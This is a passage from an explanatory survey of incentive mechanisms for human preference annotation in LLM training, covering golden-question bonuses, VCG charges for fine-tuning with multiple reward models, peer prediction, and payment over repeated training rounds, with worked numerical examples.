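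Liu and colleagues prove that the provider's loss from not seeing effort directly shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of golden questions. Going from 10 golden questions to 100 reduces the loss by a factor of about 4.5, ignoring constants (derived here). The loss shrinks this slowly because annotators adjust their effort to the test. If their effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially with $n$. But a more accurate test makes it safer to do only slightly more than the pass mark requires, so annotators reduce their effort until they are again at some risk of failing.

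A bonus that rises steadily with the number of correct answers does better in the long run, with a loss proportional to $1/n$. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, proves that no other contract improves on this rate. A pass mark still gives the provider clearer control over the minimum effort.

Golden questions should have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. If careful annotators choose the expected answer 95% of the time, someone who is careful on half the questions and guesses between two answers on the rest will choose it 72.5% of the time, and the provider can soon tell the two apart. If careful annotators choose the expected answer only 60% of the time, the half-careful annotator does so 55% of the time, and the provider needs around 50 times as many questions (derived here).

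To find clear questions, Liu and colleagues take the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the reward model matched the recorded choice for over 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. They suggest having experts check the selection. This is sensible in an online loop, where the reward model used to pick the "right" answers may have been trained on annotators' earlier labels.

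They tested the idea with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each annotator saw nine pairs of responses and judged which response in each pair was safer. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and annotators who got both right earned a bonus of half the base pay. For half the annotators, the golden questions looked like the other questions. For the rest, they contained an instruction to pick a particular response, as attention checks in surveys often do.

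| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both golden answers right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Annotators who passed were more accurate in both versions. The gap was about four percentage points larger with ordinary-looking questions, but that difference is less than one standard error for samples of this size (derived here), so the advantage over explicit instructions is uncertain. Everyone was offered a bonus, so the experiment couldn't test whether bonuses make people more careful. Two golden questions are too few for a real contract, since a person who guesses passes a quarter of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, a person who guesses passes about 0.6% of the time (derived here). Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few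 tens and a hundred golden questions.

Golden questions work better against carelessness than against strategic answers, because an annotator who answers every obvious question honestly and slants their answers to the close ones still earns the whole bonus. On matters of taste, a golden question can also penalise an honest minority, because its "right" answer is only what most people prefer. A bonus also cannot reveal an opinion that an annotator does not have, as with the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues found.

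*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes contracts, performance tests and golden questions as infeasible for ordinary, anonymous chatbot users.

### Charging for influence

A provider can let people influence the model as much as they like, but charge each person for the loss their influence causes everyone else. This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed for auctions and public projects between 1961 and 1973.

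Suppose a provider must choose between two models for three groups. The first group values model A at 5, and the other two value model B at 3 and 1. Each group values its less preferred model at zero. The provider chooses A because it has the higher total value. Without the first group, the provider would have chosen B, which is worth 4 to the other two. The first group therefore pays 4 and has a net benefit of 1. The other two pay nothing, because removing either of them wouldn't change the choice.

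The first group can't lower its payment by claiming a smaller value. If it claims anything above 4, A is chosen and it still pays 4. If it claims less than 4, B is chosen, which it doesn't want. The group that values B at 3 could get B chosen by claiming 4.5, but it would then pay 4 for something worth 3 to it (derived here).

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, extend this mechanism to language models. The paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, considers a company that fine-tunes one model for several paying groups, such as departments of a firm or hospitals in the same city. Each group $i$ reports its size $w_i$ and a reward model. The value $v_i(\pi)$ of a trained model $\pi$ to a member of the group is the average score that the group's true reward model gives its responses. The company chooses the model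 that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\,v_i(\pi) - D(\pi)$$

where $D$ is a penalty for moving away from the initial model, such as a KL penalty.

Sun and colleagues prove that without payments, this rule usually rewards misreporting. Suppose a group prefers some responses to others but gives even its least favourite a score above zero. It can gain by pretending to like that response less, whatever the other groups report. If its lowest score is already zero, it can gain from a different lie under conditions that the researchers argue almost always hold. Honesty is guaranteed to be best for a group that likes all responses equally, but such a group doesn't care about the result.

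For example, suppose two groups have one member each. The first scores response A at 1 and response B at 0.4, and the second does the reverse. The initial model produces A and B equally often, and the KL penalty has a strength of 1. If both groups report honestly, the model still produces each response 50% of the time, and its value to each group is 0.70. If the first group claims to value B at 0, the model produces A 60% of the time. Its value to the first group rises to 0.76, and its value to the second falls to 0.64 (derived here).

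The payment that removes this incentive is

$$\text{payment}_i = W_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\pi)$$

Here $W_{-i}$ is the company's objective without group $i$'s value, $\pi$ is the chosen model, and $\pi_{-i}$ is the model the company would have trained without the group. The penalty $D$ stays in $W_{-i}$, as though the initial model were another participant. After paying, the group is left with $w_i v_i(\pi) + W_{-i}(\pi)$, minus an amount it can't affect. The first two terms add up to the company's objective, so the group wants the company to maximise that objective using the group's true scores.

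In the example, the first group pays 0.044 if it is honest and 0.123 if it exaggerates. Exaggerating lowers its value minus the payment from 0.656 to 0.636, so the group no longer gains by doing it (derived here).

Sun and colleagues also prove that, for common training rules including those with a KL penalty, any truthful payment equals the VCG charge plus an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. Paid annotators wouldn't accept a bill for their work, but a provider could therefore pay each of them a fixed fee and deduct the charge from it. This lets the provider maximise total value directly, whereas the payment-free method of Kleine Buening and colleagues uses medians.

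### What the charges require

The provider needs each annotator's values in money, which a binary label doesn't supply. Landolt and colleagues infer such values from pairwise choices. They assume that costs depend linearly on known features, and that the planner knows how consistently a person chooses the better option when it is better by a given amount of money. The planner first picks the most informative comparisons. With 15 features, it needs at most 120 different pairs, which it can repeat (derived here from their formula). If it asks each person $K$ questions once, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. People who are more careless than the planner assumes will again seem to care less than they do, so it will charge them the wrong amount.

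Errors in the reward models also weaken the guarantee. If each score is off by at most $\epsilon$, a group of size $w$ can gain at most $2w\epsilon$ by misreporting its scores. If the highest possible score is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, this limit is a tenth of the most that any response could be worth to the group (derived here).

The largest practical burden is that calculating every charge requires the provider to train one additional model per participant, as if that participant were absent. Sun and colleagues suggest choosing these models from checkpoints saved during the main run, which requires almost no extra computation but loses the strict guarantee of honesty. The provider could also train the additional models for less time. This preserves honesty, but the charge may become negative, so the provider would owe the participant money.

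Sun and colleagues tested the charges on a Llama 2 model with simulated groups. In one case, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour. In the second case, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries. The groups either overstated their size or exaggerated how much their tastes differed, and both lies benefited them only when there were no charges. The researchers used existing reward models to represent the groups and chose from a limited set of blended models. The experiment shows that these lies affect a real language model, but it did not test whether people would understand the charges well enough to be honest.

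VCG is also vulnerable to collusion. If the two groups that prefer B both claim to value it at 6, the provider chooses B. Removing either group wouldn't change this, so neither pays anything. They gain 3 and 1, while the first group loses a model it values at 5 (derived here). One person with two accounts could do the same.

### Rewarding agreement

Peer prediction pays annotators according to how their reports compare with other people's, so the provider doesn't need outcomes or monetary values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces such methods to papers from 2004 and 2005. The early versions required a lot of information. In one, the provider had to know in advance how people's opinions were related, and in another, participants also had to predict what others would say.

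A simple bonus for agreement isn't enough, because it led Ines to hide her preference when she expected her colleague to disagree. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes paying an annotator for agreeing with one colleague and deducting money for agreeing with another. It chooses the two colleagues so that an honest annotator should agree more often with the first.

Suppose the provider asks Ines whether response $a$ to a prompt is better than response $b$. It asks Jack whether a third response, $c$, is better than $b$, and it asks Karim whether $c$ is better than $a$. Ines receives a dollar if her answer matches Jack's and loses a dollar if it matches Karim's.

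If Ines prefers $a$ to $b$, that suggests $a$ is good and $b$ is poor, so $c$ is more likely to beat $b$ than to beat $a$. She should therefore expect Jack to say yes more often than Karim. Suppose all three see the same quality ranking and every ranking is equally likely beforehand. When $a$ beats $b$, $c$ beats $b$ with probability 2/3 and beats $a$ with probability 1/3, so Ines expects to earn 33 cents by telling the truth and to lose 33 cents by lying (derived here).

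Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under a broad family of models that includes Bradley-Terry. Each annotator needs to judge only one pair. The provider needs at least three responses to each prompt, and may have to collect up to six times as many comparisons as it otherwise would to get the necessary overlaps. In two existing datasets, on sushi preferences and music listening, honest reporting earned more than misreporting even though the data didn't fit the assumptions perfectly.

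### Equilibria without information

Honesty is rarely the only equilibrium. If everyone always chooses the first response, a simple agreement bonus pays them all in full for no work. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) points out that nobody gains by deviating alone, because an annotator who does so matches nobody and earns nothing. According to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), honesty typically isn't the best-paid equilibrium in the original method either, although a provider can make it so for binary answers by choosing the scoring rule carefully.

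Some designs keep the uninformative equilibrium but make it unattractive. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) scores each person's forecast against a later person's, and pays nothing to anyone after the first if they all repeat the same uninformative forecast. Chen and colleagues' payment has a similar effect. If everyone always says yes, Ines matches both Jack and Karim, so the bonus and the deduction cancel out.

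However, if all annotators reverse their answers, they earn as much as they would by answering honestly. The provider can't detect this from the reports alone, but a few golden questions, whose answers it already knows, would reveal it.

A shared shortcut is more worrying because it can earn annotators more than honesty does. If honest judgements match the true ranking only 80% of the time, independently of one another, the expected payment for honesty falls to 12 cents. If the annotators instead agree to always choose the longer response, their answers fit a ranking by length perfectly, and each can expect 33 cents (derived here). In a fine-tuning loop, the provider would then be paying annotators to make the model long-winded. Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover such shortcuts, because annotators in their model can base a report only on their own preference.

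Annotators can arrive at such a rule without meeting. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which workers on Mechanical Turk played a simple peer-prediction game and could see what each combination of answers would pay. They quickly settled on untruthful answers that paid more. The review adds that people often answer truthfully even without an incentive to do so, so a badly designed payment can be worse than a flat fee. Real labelling tasks are less transparent than this game, which makes coordination harder, but annotators on long contracts have more time to learn which answers pay more.

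Even when annotators don't coordinate, one with unusual tastes may have a reason to lie. Chen and colleagues assume that everyone's judgement comes from the same underlying ranking, with some noise. If Ines knows that her colleagues' ranking is the opposite of hers, then on average she loses 33 cents by answering honestly and earns 33 cents by lying (derived here). Peer prediction therefore works better for questions where annotators try to perceive the same quality, such as clarity, than for questions where they want different things.

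The form of payment also matters. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) note that the usual proofs show only that honesty maximises an annotator's expected score. This is enough only if payment is linear in the score, and providers often prefer to pay a bonus for passing a threshold. The paper therefore seeks a stronger guarantee: for any threshold, honesty gives annotators at least as good a chance of exceeding it as dishonesty does. It finds that no existing peer-prediction method naturally provides this without strong assumptions, and proposes one that does for binary answers.

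### Paying over many rounds

Repeated training makes lying more valuable if the provider keeps using old labels. Suppose it runs six rounds of equal size and trains each reward model on all the data so far, as Meta did for Llama 3. A first-round label's share of the dataset falls to half its initial value in the second round and a sixth in the last. Summed over all six rounds, the label's influence is about 2.45 times its influence in the first. If the annotator cares equally about all six models, $v$ grows by the same factor, and the distortion in the scoring example rises from 0.1 to about 0.25 (derived here).

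Delay weakens the penalty. If the provider learns outcomes ten rounds later, and annotators who leave before then forfeit their bonus, an annotator with a 10% chance of leaving after each round has only a 35% chance of collecting it. The distortion then grows from 0.1 to 0.29 (derived here). The provider can avoid this by paying the bonus even to annotators who have left. This is better than using past scores only to set future pay, which gives annotators no reason to be honest in their last round.

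Paying annotators by score can be expensive. Suppose ten annotators each judge 1,000 pairs a week, and the provider pays a dollar per pair minus the squared error. If the average squared error is 0.2, the weekly bill is $8,000. The annotators would still earn $7,500 in total if they reported 0.5 every time, so they could earn most of that money without thinking about the pairs (derived here). The provider could deduct a fixed amount per pair, but inaccurate annotators might then owe it money. Dividing a fixed budget in proportion to scores would make spending predictable, but it would give annotators the same reason to hedge as competing for a share of the weight.

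VCG charges are harder to calculate in online fine-tuning, because an annotator's influence on this week's model also affects what others judge next week. To measure the full effect, the provider would have to run a separate training loop for each annotator, leaving out that annotator's feedback. With 20 annotators and weekly updates, that means 1,040 additional training runs a year (derived here). The models in these loops would also generate responses that nobody had judged, so the provider would have to collect new labels or guess them.

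Hao and Duan adjust weights instead of paying for honesty, partly because of such difficulties. In their 2024 paper, they object that monetary mechanisms involve "complicated billing issues" and that earlier proposals assume people give feedback only once. In 2026, they add that paying mobile users for each query is costly.

The billing objection is reasonable for people who report traffic through a navigation app, since most of them have no payment arrangement with the provider. It is weaker for professional annotation, where the provider or its data vendor already pays every annotator and can combine a week's scores into one bonus. Prolific, for example, lets researchers pay bonuses after a task. The provider could also use Hao and Duan's own weights to set pay. Their other objection still applies to most of the payment methods described here, because the proofs for those methods cover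 a single collection of feedback and give no guarantee against annotators who plan several models ahead.
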